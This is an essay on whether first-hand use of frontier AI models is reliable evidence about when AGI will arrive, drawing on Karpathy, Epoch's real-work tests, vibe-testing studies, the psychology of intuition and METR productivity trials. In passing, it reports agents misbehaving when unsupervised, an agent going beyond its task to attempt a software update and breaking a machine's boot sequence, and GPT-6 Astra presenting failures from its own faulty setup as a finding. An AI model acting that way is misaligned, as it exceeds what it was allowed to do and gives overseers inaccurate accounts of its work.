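# Hands-on experience with frontier AI models as evidence about when AGI will arrive

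## What does it mean to say that you must use the models to understand them?

People who train the most advanced AI models, or work with them every day, often say that the experience changed their view of where AI is heading in a way no written account could have. They usually mean their view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive work, though definitions vary. A person's beliefs about when AGI will arrive are called their timeline. Strictly, a timeline is a probability distribution over dates, but in conversation the word usually means just the median. Hands-on experience has shortened some people's timelines and lengthened others'. Either way, it is hard for everyone else to decide how far to change their own timelines based on something they have not seen.

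Andrej Karpathy made the case for hands-on experience in a much-quoted post on X in April 2026. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and later ran AI at Tesla (Roytburg 2026, *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of ‘vibe coding’*). He described two groups "speaking past each other". One group had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and was laughing at its blunders. The other paid for the best coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a computer terminal or a browser. Karpathy wrote that people in the second group now watch agents get through programming problems that would normally take days or weeks.

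Karpathy gave two reasons for the gap. One is that people judge AI by old or free models. His example was ChatGPT's voice mode, which had failed at simple questions in popular videos. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) added that voice mode runs on a much older and weaker model than the one behind OpenAI's paid products. When he wrote, it gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. Few people would guess this, because an AI you can talk to feels as if it should be the smartest one.

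The other reason applies even to people who pay for the best models. Karpathy argued that these models have improved most in technical work where a computer can check the answer. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Code suits this well because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Nobody has an equally easy and reliable way to score an essay or a piece of advice. Businesses also pay well for coding, so AI companies assign more staff to it. Someone who pays for a top model and asks it for holiday tips may therefore notice very little improvement.

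These two reasons have different implications for AGI timelines. If the only problem were that sceptics had used outdated models, they could catch up in a month, and heavy users would simply be better informed. But if the gains are concentrated in tasks where a computer can check the answers, programmers have a skewed sample too. They see the kind of cognitive work in which progress has been fastest, while a forecast of AGI has to cover all kinds. Karpathy seems partly aware of this. He wrote that the technical group suffers most from "AI Psychosis" (his quotation marks), while insisting that the improvements behind it are real.

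A few days later, the news site Axios described the same gap in *The three realities of AI*, dividing the public into three groups: power users, who run agents around the clock; doubters, who still picture glitchy chatbots; and resisters, who think they know where AI is going and want no part of it. Its example of an extreme power user was Karpathy, who had told a podcast that he spent 16 hours a day issuing commands to swarms of agents. Axios also cited a March report by Anthropic, which found that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. That fits the idea that people discover what the models can do through practice, although people for whom the models work well are also the most likely to keep using them.

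The typology leaves out two relevant groups: people who know agents well and remain unimpressed, and people who hardly use them but expect AGI fairly soon. Karpathy was close to the first group as recently as October 2025, when he reserved his strongest criticism for agents (Fortune, 2025).

In September 2026, Axios's *Behind the Curtain* contrasted a mid-career manager with a data scientist at Anthropic. The manager, who sees talk of upheaval as hype, has little time to experiment, uses AI as a search engine and to improve emails, and finds it sometimes delightful and sometimes unimpressive. The data scientist, who takes such talk as fact, watches rapidly improving models all day, "often mesmerized, even spooked", and spends nights and weekends discussing with like-minded people whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humanity.

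The data scientist in the sketch spends long hours with the models, has early access to models that the public cannot try, and socializes with people who already hold the same belief. Any of these could have produced that belief, and an outsider who hears "I see it every day at work" cannot tell which one did.

### Four kinds of experience

It helps to sort experience by how people use the models. Casual use means asking occasional questions, often of whatever model is free. People learn from it how a product handles ordinary requests, but they learn little about the upper limit of frontier models, which are the most capable models in existence at a given time, released or not.

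Heavy professional use means handing over whole pieces of work. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* is a first-person account of this by someone outside the AI companies who returned to programming because Claude Code had made it practical, and noticed many other lapsed engineers doing the same. Karpathy went further in March 2026, leaving an agent alone for two days to improve the training code for a small language model. Roytburg reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which by Karpathy's account cut training time by 11 per cent when he applied them to a larger model.

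However, heavy users do not all see the same thing. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a good deal of bad behaviour from agents run for long stretches without supervision, on hard tasks whose results are difficult to check. It predicts that people who work closely with a model on ordinary software tasks will meet these problems much less. So two professionals could use the same model all year and honestly disagree about how trustworthy it is.

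Outsiders cannot check claims based on unreleased models. Karpathy's April post relied only on products that anyone could buy, but Axios notes that the big AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future ones months in advance. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck and Anders recall a longer lead for GPT-4, whose main training OpenAI finished about seven months before release. They think competition has since shortened such delays, and they point out that employees learn mostly about their own company, which keeps some secrets even from them. Overall, they guess that working inside a company would give a well-connected outside researcher about two and a half months of foresight. That estimate concerns information that would help make AI safe, so it does not apply directly to timelines.

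Many people who have access to an unreleased model take no part in training models. Those who do can learn which changes produced an improvement and how much it cost, which is evidence about whether the next improvement will come as easily. Buck and Anders give the example of the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about these laws before Google's DeepMind published them, and knowing about them would have helped outsiders predict progress.

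One person can gain several of these kinds of experience. Karpathy had trained models for years, wrote his April post as a heavy user outside the big companies, and in May joined Anthropic's pretraining team, which works on the large-scale first stage of building a model. His testimony from before May therefore rests on different experience from his testimony after it.

### Do company employees have the most hands-on experience?

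The people with the most hands-on experience may not be the best judges of when AGI will arrive. Ajeya Cotra and another commenter disagreed about this in early 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, in the comments on Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues' 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*. Cotra, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy at the time of the dialogue, wrote that she now deferred heavily on timelines to engineers at two non-profits: METR, which measures what agents can do, and Redwood Research, which studies the risks of AI. She said they understood the arguments she cared about and had far more practice with the best tools, while she still did not use AI regularly in her work. (She had joined METR by the time of Cotra and Lee's later conversation, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*) She granted that AI company employees "of course" had the most hands-on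 experience, but she found them less rigorous about the arguments. Some also had a record of predicting AGI too early, which she thought was to be expected given their incentives and social climate.

The reply challenged the "of course". The commenter wrote that most company employees do not spend their time trying to get as much work as possible out of current systems or tracking how useful those systems are becoming. The commenter claimed to have more experience running agents than company staff who do not work on agents, but accepted that the minority of staff who build agents with non-public models are ahead. A further comment in *AI Timelines* added that the companies are often less willing to do reckless things such as "letting agents run amok on my machines".

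The commenter was probably Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive and the same Buck as in the two-and-a-half-month estimate. The remark about recklessness fits his experience. Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence* describes how an agent he had built was told only to connect to his desktop computer, but went on to attempt a software update and botched it.

Part of this reply is out of date. At the time, another participant agreed that the companies had shown surprisingly little interest in agents. By May 2026, Anthropic was hiring Karpathy to start a team that would use Claude to speed up its own research. Employees who barely use agents are presumably rarer now, but I would still ask, as the reply does, what a given employee does all day.

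### Three claims in one

"You have to use the models" can support the claim that a particular model is very capable, that progress is fast, or that AGI will arrive by a given date. Speakers easily shift from one of these claims to another, but each needs more support than the one before.

To know that a model is very capable, someone has to watch it do difficult things and have a fair idea of how difficult they are. Difficulty can be hard to judge even with published scores. Cotra had concluded from several benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models) that agents could already do self-contained programming tasks that take human experts several hours. Another commenter objected that in a recent test on CyBench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, every model had failed all ten attempts at nearly all the tasks that took humans more than 40 minutes. Someone else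 answered that those human times came from the fastest professional teams, and that an ordinary specialist would need far longer. A user with only a strong impression of a model has the same difficulty, without a score to work from.

Judging whether progress is fast requires comparing models over time. Long-standing users can do this because they remember what last year's model got wrong. But if experienced users succeed more often, as the Anthropic report found, some of the improvement they notice is their own. Measurement avoids this problem. One commenter in *AI Timelines* cited METR's estimate that the length of task agents can complete had been doubling roughly every 200 days and had reached 40 minutes by early 2025. The same commenter was uneasy that the estimate counts a task as within reach if the agent succeeds half the time, a success rate that would be too low for a person to keep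 most jobs.

Karpathy wrote about AI capabilities and how fast they were improving, but gave no date for AGI. Predicting a date also requires a definition of AGI and views on whether the trend will last and what else has to happen first. The 2023 dialogue shows how widely forecasts can still differ. Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. Asked when AI would be able to do 99 per cent of the jobs that people then did fully remotely, they gave medians of 13, 4 and 40 years. By early 2025 Erdil agreed that progress had been faster than he expected and cut his estimate to 30 years, which was still decades longer than Kokotajlo's.

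More recent evidence has the same limitation. Rob Wiblin, reviewing the signs of acceleration in 2026, found them impressive but less decisive than they first look, partly because models still struggle with messy real-world tasks. He argues that how much this weakness matters is one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. The definition matters too. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to spell out what "powerful AI" would mean before estimating the chance of it arriving by Anthropic's date at around 6 per cent.

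Kokotajlo responded to the worry that programmers see an unrepresentative slice of AI by arguing that coding is the slice that matters, because AI that can do AI research would speed up everything else. He took heavy use of AI for coding inside the companies as a sign that this was on schedule. Cotra got almost no use out of AI herself but largely accepted the argument. She had, however, expected a working assistant by then that would book flights and shop for simple goods, and she counted its absence as at least some evidence for longer timelines. She told Kokotajlo that the strength of this evidence depended on whether you thought superintelligence by 2027 required such assistants in 2024. She wrote that many people strongly believed it did, that he hardly believed it at all, and that she was somewhere in the middle.

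## What can using or training a model show that published results do not?

Most published results about AI models are benchmark scores, and the best argument for hands-on experience is that users can see things the scores leave out. A clear example came in November 2026 from the research group Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level at the top of the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave these two models and four others tasks drawn from Epoch's own work, and Epoch graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable. Anyone who had used both models for a month of similar work would probably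 have noticed a gap that large, even though it did not appear in the index.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round of the same kind of test, in which the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65 per cent. The score is the share of items on a grading checklist that the model's work satisfied, and 100 would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The round had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong and colleagues warn that 65 per cent does not mean two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have satisfied the easier items.

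In one example, GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return any answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A colleague who read that write-up would learn something about Astra's judgement that a score leaves out. In the November round, Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. Heavy users talk about the same sorts of behaviour.

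Hong and colleagues give three reasons why models' benchmark scores differ from their performance on real work. Benchmark designers often base the difficulty on what earlier AI could do, without comparing it with human performance. They also tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train their models for the test.

However, hands-on experience with a model on one kind of work can mislead people about how well it does another. In the same month as Epoch's test, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different set of 206 professional tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, although they found it poor at software engineering. Their tasks came from fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, where they expect frontier models to matter most. A trader and an Epoch researcher could therefore form opposite opinions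 of the two models and both be right about their own work.

More detailed published results would capture some of what users notice. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch's index for the previous generation of models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed in software engineering, by 164 to 167. Human grading also helps. For the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, people judged whether AI work on real freelance projects was at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects when the benchmark came out, and Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent. Someone who reads those two figures learns much of what a user would learn by giving the models similar projects.

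### What people look for when they try a model

Many users test models informally with their own prompts, which people in the field call vibe-testing. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied this practice in *From Feelings to Metrics* by surveying 51 volunteers, recruited through sites such as X and Reddit, and collecting 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news articles and YouTube reviews. Nearly all the volunteers were AI experts or other technical people, and 92 per cent used AI every day, so the survey provides little evidence about the general public.

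Of these volunteers, 82 per cent had vibe-tested a model. The most common methods were trying tasks from their own work and comparing two models' answers side by side. Some deliberately gave vague instructions to see how the model would respond, or repeated a prompt to see whether the answer changed. Asked how they judged the answers, 92 per cent named correctness, 59 per cent clarity and 41 per cent how well the answer fitted into their work. 86 per cent had come across a model that felt significantly different from what they would expect from its benchmark scores. They most often said that benchmarks don't measure how well a model suits their working habits and style, but they also mentioned trust, stability and the handling of ambiguity. Itzhak and colleagues also used vibe-testing to choose the two models that helped them sort the public comparisons.

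They then ran an experiment to see whether personal testing can change which model wins. They invented four users, ranging from a beginner to an advanced developer, and had a model rewrite standard programming exercises as each user might have put them. Other models compared pairs of answers from that user's point of view, although an answer that failed the exercise's tests automatically lost to one that passed. With the original wording, GPT-5.1 won only 3 per cent of the beginner's comparisons against GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model. With the beginner's wording, it won 77 per cent. With neutral rewording it won 6 per cent, so rewording alone does not explain the reversal. For the advanced developer, personal wording cut GPT-5.1's share of wins from 91 to 58 per cent.

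Itzhak and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 tends to give short solutions, while the smaller model writes more like a tutor. With the original wording, human judges mostly agreed with the AI judges. With the personal wording, the human check was small and inconclusive, so some of the reversal may reflect the AI judges' preferences.

The experiment suggests that users learn something real about models that a standard benchmark can get backwards. But much of what they learn is how well a model suits them, which has little to do with when AGI will arrive. A model that copes with vague instructions and gives stable results is closer to doing a whole job, while one with a pleasant tone may be no closer. When a user says that a new model feels much smarter, it therefore matters which of these qualities the user noticed.

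### Why the evidence stays private

When a user notices something that bears on AGI timelines, other people may not have the evidence because it is confidential, tacit, too bulky to share, or out of date by the time anyone could check it.

Confidential evidence includes impressions from early access to models and results from training them. Readers can usually check the impressions soon. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, described using Fable 5.2 "quite a bit" before its launch, and readers could try the model themselves afterward. Training results can stay secret for much longer. For instance, OpenAI did not publish its record of pretraining loss, which measures how well its base models predict unseen text, until November 2026.

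People who train models also know whether a score went up because of more computing power, a better method, or practice on tasks that resemble the test. They know about failed attempts, which companies have little reason to publish. This inside knowledge does not always lead people to expect AGI sooner. An employee who knows that an impressive result came from narrow practice, or cost far more than the last one, has a reason to expect slower progress than the public does. A company could share all of this at any time, though doing so would hurt its business somewhat.

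Tacit knowledge is harder to share because the person who has it cannot fully put it into words. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that we can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins found that scientists relied on tacit knowledge in British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of carbon dioxide laser. Published papers described the design, but Collins found no one who had built a working laser from papers alone. The groups that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had already built one, and talking to a go-between who had not built one was not enough. Even the successful builders did not always know which details mattered. For example, the length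 of certain electrical leads mattered, but a visitor could copy a layout with short leads without either the visitor or the host realising that their length was important.

Both training and using a large model probably involve a good deal of knowledge like this. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Fable 5.2 will not be noticeably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommends it for tasks that are difficult, complex or long. A newcomer would still have to learn which tasks are difficult for a model. Mollick writes that the gaps in Fable 5.2's abilities no longer show up as simple errors, "which makes it harder to describe".

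His best example is a website he asked Fable to build about a demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable fixed each problem within minutes after he pointed it out, but corrected none of them unprompted. Mollick was unsure whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions. His account conveys part of the experience, but a reader who has seen a few dozen such failures would presumably learn more from it than someone who has seen none.

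People can sometimes put tacit knowledge into words when asked about specific cases. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a newborn intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Researchers asked them detailed questions about particular cases and compiled a list of the signs they had noticed. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then used the findings to create a training programme for new nurses. Nobody could build such a programme from a general statement like "I just know", but a heavy user of AI could answer the same sort of detailed questions about particular sessions.

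Heavy use of a model can produce more evidence than a reviewer can pass on. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, reviewers at the AI newsletter Latent Space reported that they had used more than 20 billion tokens during early access. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word, so a person reading nonstop would need more than a century to read that many. Much of the text was probably the same material fed back to the model at every step, but still no reader could repeat the exercise, and a list of highlights depends on who picks them. In principle, a reviewer could solve this by releasing the logs of a random sample of sessions, including the failures, if the work in them were not private.

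Hands-on evidence also goes out of date quickly. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, wrote in September that three models had made him stop and say "whoa" in twelve months: Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Fable 5 in June, and GPT-6 Astra the week before he wrote. By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so a sceptic who checked his account two months later would have been testing a different product. Users can preserve the evidence by recording the prompt and the result at the time, but if a company withdraws the old model, nobody outside the company can run the test again.

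Part of what impressed Jozefiak about Fable 5 was how rarely he had to fix its output. Users could count these corrections and easily share the number, though they often report only a feeling.

### When does practice make intuition reliable?

People with private evidence can still misinterpret it. Klein spent much of his career studying experts with good instincts, such as fire commanders who could tell that a building was about to collapse, while Kahneman spent much of his on experiments in which intuition went wrong. Kahneman traced his scepticism about intuition to his time in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt that he understood each candidate, a feeling he called the illusion of validity.

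They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which something in a situation reminds the expert of a pattern in memory. This works only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable signs of what is happening or will happen next. The person also needs enough opportunity to learn those signs, which in practice means many cases with prompt, clear feedback on each. A nurse sees many sick babies and soon finds out which ones had an infection. A stock trader also gets plenty of practice but lacks reliable public signs to learn from, because a share's price would already reflect them.

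In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his hunches kept coming true.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein write that people "have no way to know where their intuitions came from", and that confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, regardless of its quality. Flimsy, repetitive evidence can therefore make people very confident. A thousand sessions of one kind of work with one model may be less informative than they feel, because many of them repeat the same evidence.

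### Applying the conditions to AI

Hands-on experience seems most promising for judging whether today's model can do a familiar task. A programmer who gives an agent similar jobs every day sees hundreds of cases and often finds out within minutes whether the code passes its tests. After a few months, that programmer may well have a feel for which jobs will go wrong, and an outsider should take that feel seriously even if the programmer cannot explain it.

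This skill is likely to be uneven, though, as Kahneman and Klein think expertise usually is. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Programmers quickly learn whether their code runs, but it can take years to learn whether anyone can maintain it. In ordinary work, they never see how long the same job would have taken without AI, and they can misjudge the difference. In a trial by METR, experienced developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

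Mollick's tests of Fable 5.2 include both sorts of judgement. He asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console, and he could see straight away that the games worked. He also told it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. He thought the plan would have been impressive from a team of his MBA students, and his opinion deserves some weight because he teaches entrepreneurship and regularly evaluates business plans. But he stopped the experiment before Fable tried to run the business. He suspects he could make a real attempt at it with a few hours of human work a week, but this hasn't been tested.

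Even in the easy case, signs of trouble that a user learned from one model may mean something else in the next. Hesitant wording, for example, might have been a good warning of an error in an old model but not in its replacement. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau which found that experts do better when the thing they judge stays the same, whereas frontier models change every few months.

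Judging the speed of progress is harder. A user who has had three big surprises in a year has only three cases to learn from, and has also become better at using AI in the meantime. People who train models are better placed because they can predict how an experiment will turn out, run it, and learn the answer, perhaps within days for a small one. After hundreds of experiments, a researcher may have a good sense of which ideas will work, which is probably an insider's strongest claim to private insight. That sense applies mainly to the next few steps, since even large companies train few models at full scale.

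Predicting the date of AGI does not meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, because nobody has been able to learn from repeated cases which early signs precede AGI. Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is an impossible task, citing Philip Tetlock's long study in which highly educated experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

AGI may be easier to forecast than politics, because some people expect it within a few years and measures such as the length of task that agents can complete have followed a steadier path. But if the forecast depends on a steady trend, someone who has never used a model can extend it too. Experience helps in judging whether the trend measures the right thing. For example, a user who has watched a model mistake its own faulty set-up for a discovery knows something about what a rising score leaves out.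 That observation can support an explicit argument about timelines, and it is much better grounded than a gut feeling about the date.

Someone asked when AGI will arrive may really be answering how amazing the latest model seemed last week. Kahneman and Klein describe how people answer a hard question by replacing it with an easier one. Told that a student called Julie read fluently at the age of four and asked to guess her university grades, most people think of grades as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly linked. The Latent Space reviewers were more careful. They noted that "Greg", presumably OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, had said that AGI was here, but they said they were not qualified to talk about such things and went back to the practical tasks they had tried.

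### First-hand impressions can make predictions worse

Hands-on experience could make a forecast worse even when the forecaster also looks at the published numbers. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) tested a similar possibility for interviews. In the study, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed another student for 20 minutes, with questions of their own choosing, and then predicted that student's grades for one term. The researchers also gave them the student's earlier average grade and told them it was the best statistical predictor available. Most of the interviewers then predicted the grades of a second student they had not met, using background information and past grades.

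Predictions made without an interview had a correlation of 0.61 with the actual grades, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no relationship. After an interview, the correlation fell to 0.31. Using the earlier average alone would have given 0.65. Dana and colleagues attribute the drop to the interview producing a lot of irrelevant detail, which led people to rely less on the one useful fact they had, the earlier average.

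In some of the interviews, the student secretly began giving random answers halfway through, choosing each one by the first letters of the question's last two words, regardless of the truth. The interviews carried on much as before. Interviewers who received random answers were just as likely as the others to say they had learned a lot about the person and obtained useful information. In a further experiment, participants said they would rather have a random interview than none.

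The evidence that interviews reduce accuracy is weaker than the evidence that they create a false sense of understanding. Interviews clearly reduced accuracy in the first experiment but made no measurable difference in a second. The reduction was still statistically significant when Dana and colleagues combined the two experiments.

Using an AI model at work is a much better basis than a 20-minute interview for deciding questions such as whether to trust an agent with next week's work. Each attempt at a real job is a sample of what the user wants to judge, and many users have seen hundreds of them. Dana and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to somebody who starts with a timeline based on long-run trends and then changes it sharply after a remarkable weekend with a new model. The weekend supplies vivid detail and a story that makes sense of it, but the students in the experiment got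 both from random answers.

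## How accurate are users' impressions of what models can do?

Researchers can test users' impressions of AI by asking people how much a model helps them and then measuring how much it does. In the best-known test, METR's trial of early 2025, experienced developers believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. METR recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, who had worked on their project for an average of five years (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

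Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for that job. The developers completed 246 jobs, which took an average of about two hours each. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the leading models.

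The developers forecast that AI would cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, but tasks took them 19 per cent longer when they could use it. After the study, they still estimated that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent.

Becker and colleagues also described the study and the projects to 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning, and asked them to predict the result. The economists expected AI to save 39 per cent of the time and the machine learning experts 38 per cent. The machine learning experts, some of whom worked at frontier AI companies, knew the most about the models, but their predictions were further off than the developers' were.

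The developers had a good sense of how long their work would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for jobs done with AI and 0.59 for jobs done without it. But they misjudged how AI affected those times. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence either way on whether developers were trading speed for ease.

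Lack of practice doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

The trial provides little evidence about how useful AI is to other programmers, as Becker and colleagues stress. These developers knew their projects extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were also large and had strict standards. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution for several of the same projects, although it left out things like documentation and tests. So a developer who was impressed by the model's abilities may have been right about them but wrong about how much time it saved.

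### Do users always overestimate AI?

People sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, compares METR's trial with an earlier one of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Everyone in the earlier trial did the same small, self-contained job, writing a web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot finished 56 per cent faster but, on average, estimated their gain at about 35 per cent. The 56 per cent figure is uncertain, with a range from 21 to 89 per cent. Lobentanzer thinks the two trials' results differ because AI works better on a simple, well-defined job than on a large project full of unwritten rules.

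Lobentanzer also describes a study of 252 physicians who used AI to draft notes from their consultations. Of these, 86.5 per cent thought it had reduced the time they spent on documentation, but overall, the time physicians thought they had saved was not associated with the recorded change. This is worse than a consistent bias, which an outsider could subtract, because the physicians' impressions didn't indicate who had benefited.

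*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's estimates improve as they use AI more, in three studies with 2,691 participants and 24 short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. People expected a chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds per task. It saved 7.5 seconds, which was too little to distinguish from no saving. On the easier tasks, the chatbot made people about 10 seconds slower, because writing or pasting a prompt took longer than doing the task.

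In the last study, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to do two tasks with AI and others to do them alone. Those who had used AI then chose it for 44.5 per cent of the following tasks, compared with 27.7 per cent for the others. They were also more inclined to believe that AI was faster. Two small tasks provide very little experience, and professionals who run agents all day have no reason to use them for something as simple as adding two numbers. But people don't learn how much time AI saves just by using it, even when the task takes a minute and they could have timed it themselves.

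### METR's second trial

METR started a new trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results do not reliably show how much AI helped, mainly because so many developers no longer wanted to work without it.

The trial had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers had also taken part in the first trial, and they now took 18 per cent less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR reports these results as a "speedup" of -18% and -4%, where the minus sign means that AI saved time. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

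METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Developers who joined had to do about half of their tasks, chosen at random, without AI, and a growing share refused to take part. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If the missing people and tasks were the ones AI helped most, the trial underestimated the gain.

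The METR (2026) study had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

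This argument depends partly on developers' beliefs about AI, which the first trial showed to be unreliable. Someone who refuses to work without AI may be faster with it or may just enjoy the work more. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, which is quicker and less tiring. Still, people who turn down paid work give up income, so their refusal is better evidence than a casual remark about how much AI helps.

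An error large enough to turn a modest gain into a loss would not cancel out a very large one. In the first trial, developers believed that AI had cut their time to 80 per cent of what they would otherwise have needed, but the actual figure was 119 per cent, about one and a half times what they believed. If the developer with the 20-hour tasks was wrong by the same factor, AI would still have made that work between six and seven times as fast. Whether people who claim very large gains also make larger errors is an open question.

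METR's account of the second trial doesn't compare developers' beliefs with the measured results, so it isn't clear whether developers were still misjudging AI as badly by the end of 2025.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a more recent pilot, avoids the refusals by letting everyone use AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning, or further training, a model. METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. Jozefiak had named Fable 5 as one of the three models that most surprised him in a year, and on this task, at least, it did improve on Opus 4.6. The pilot covers only one task, and because everyone used AI, it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with having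 no AI.

### What people say in surveys

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Speed and value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour. Doing this by hand might have taken a week, so the researcher seems to have saved a lot of time, but without AI they wouldn't have built it. METR thinks value is closer to what matters for estimating how much AI speeds up AI research. Value is also harder for respondents to judge. Two of the three questions about it should have produced roughly equivalent answers, but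 the answers differed noticeably.

Survey respondents in 2026 estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial was under way at that time, and the developers in it were working more slowly with AI. Both findings could be true, since the survey covered different people doing different work and asked about value rather than speed. But respondents had to recall their work from a year earlier and compare it with what they would have done without AI, and probably few people can do that accurately.

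METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have lowered their estimates because they knew that developers in the first trial had overestimated the benefits, which could have made their answers more accurate or led them to overcorrect. They may also do work that AI helps with less, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where it would help more. METR leans slightly towards thinking that knowing about the earlier result made its staff more accurate.

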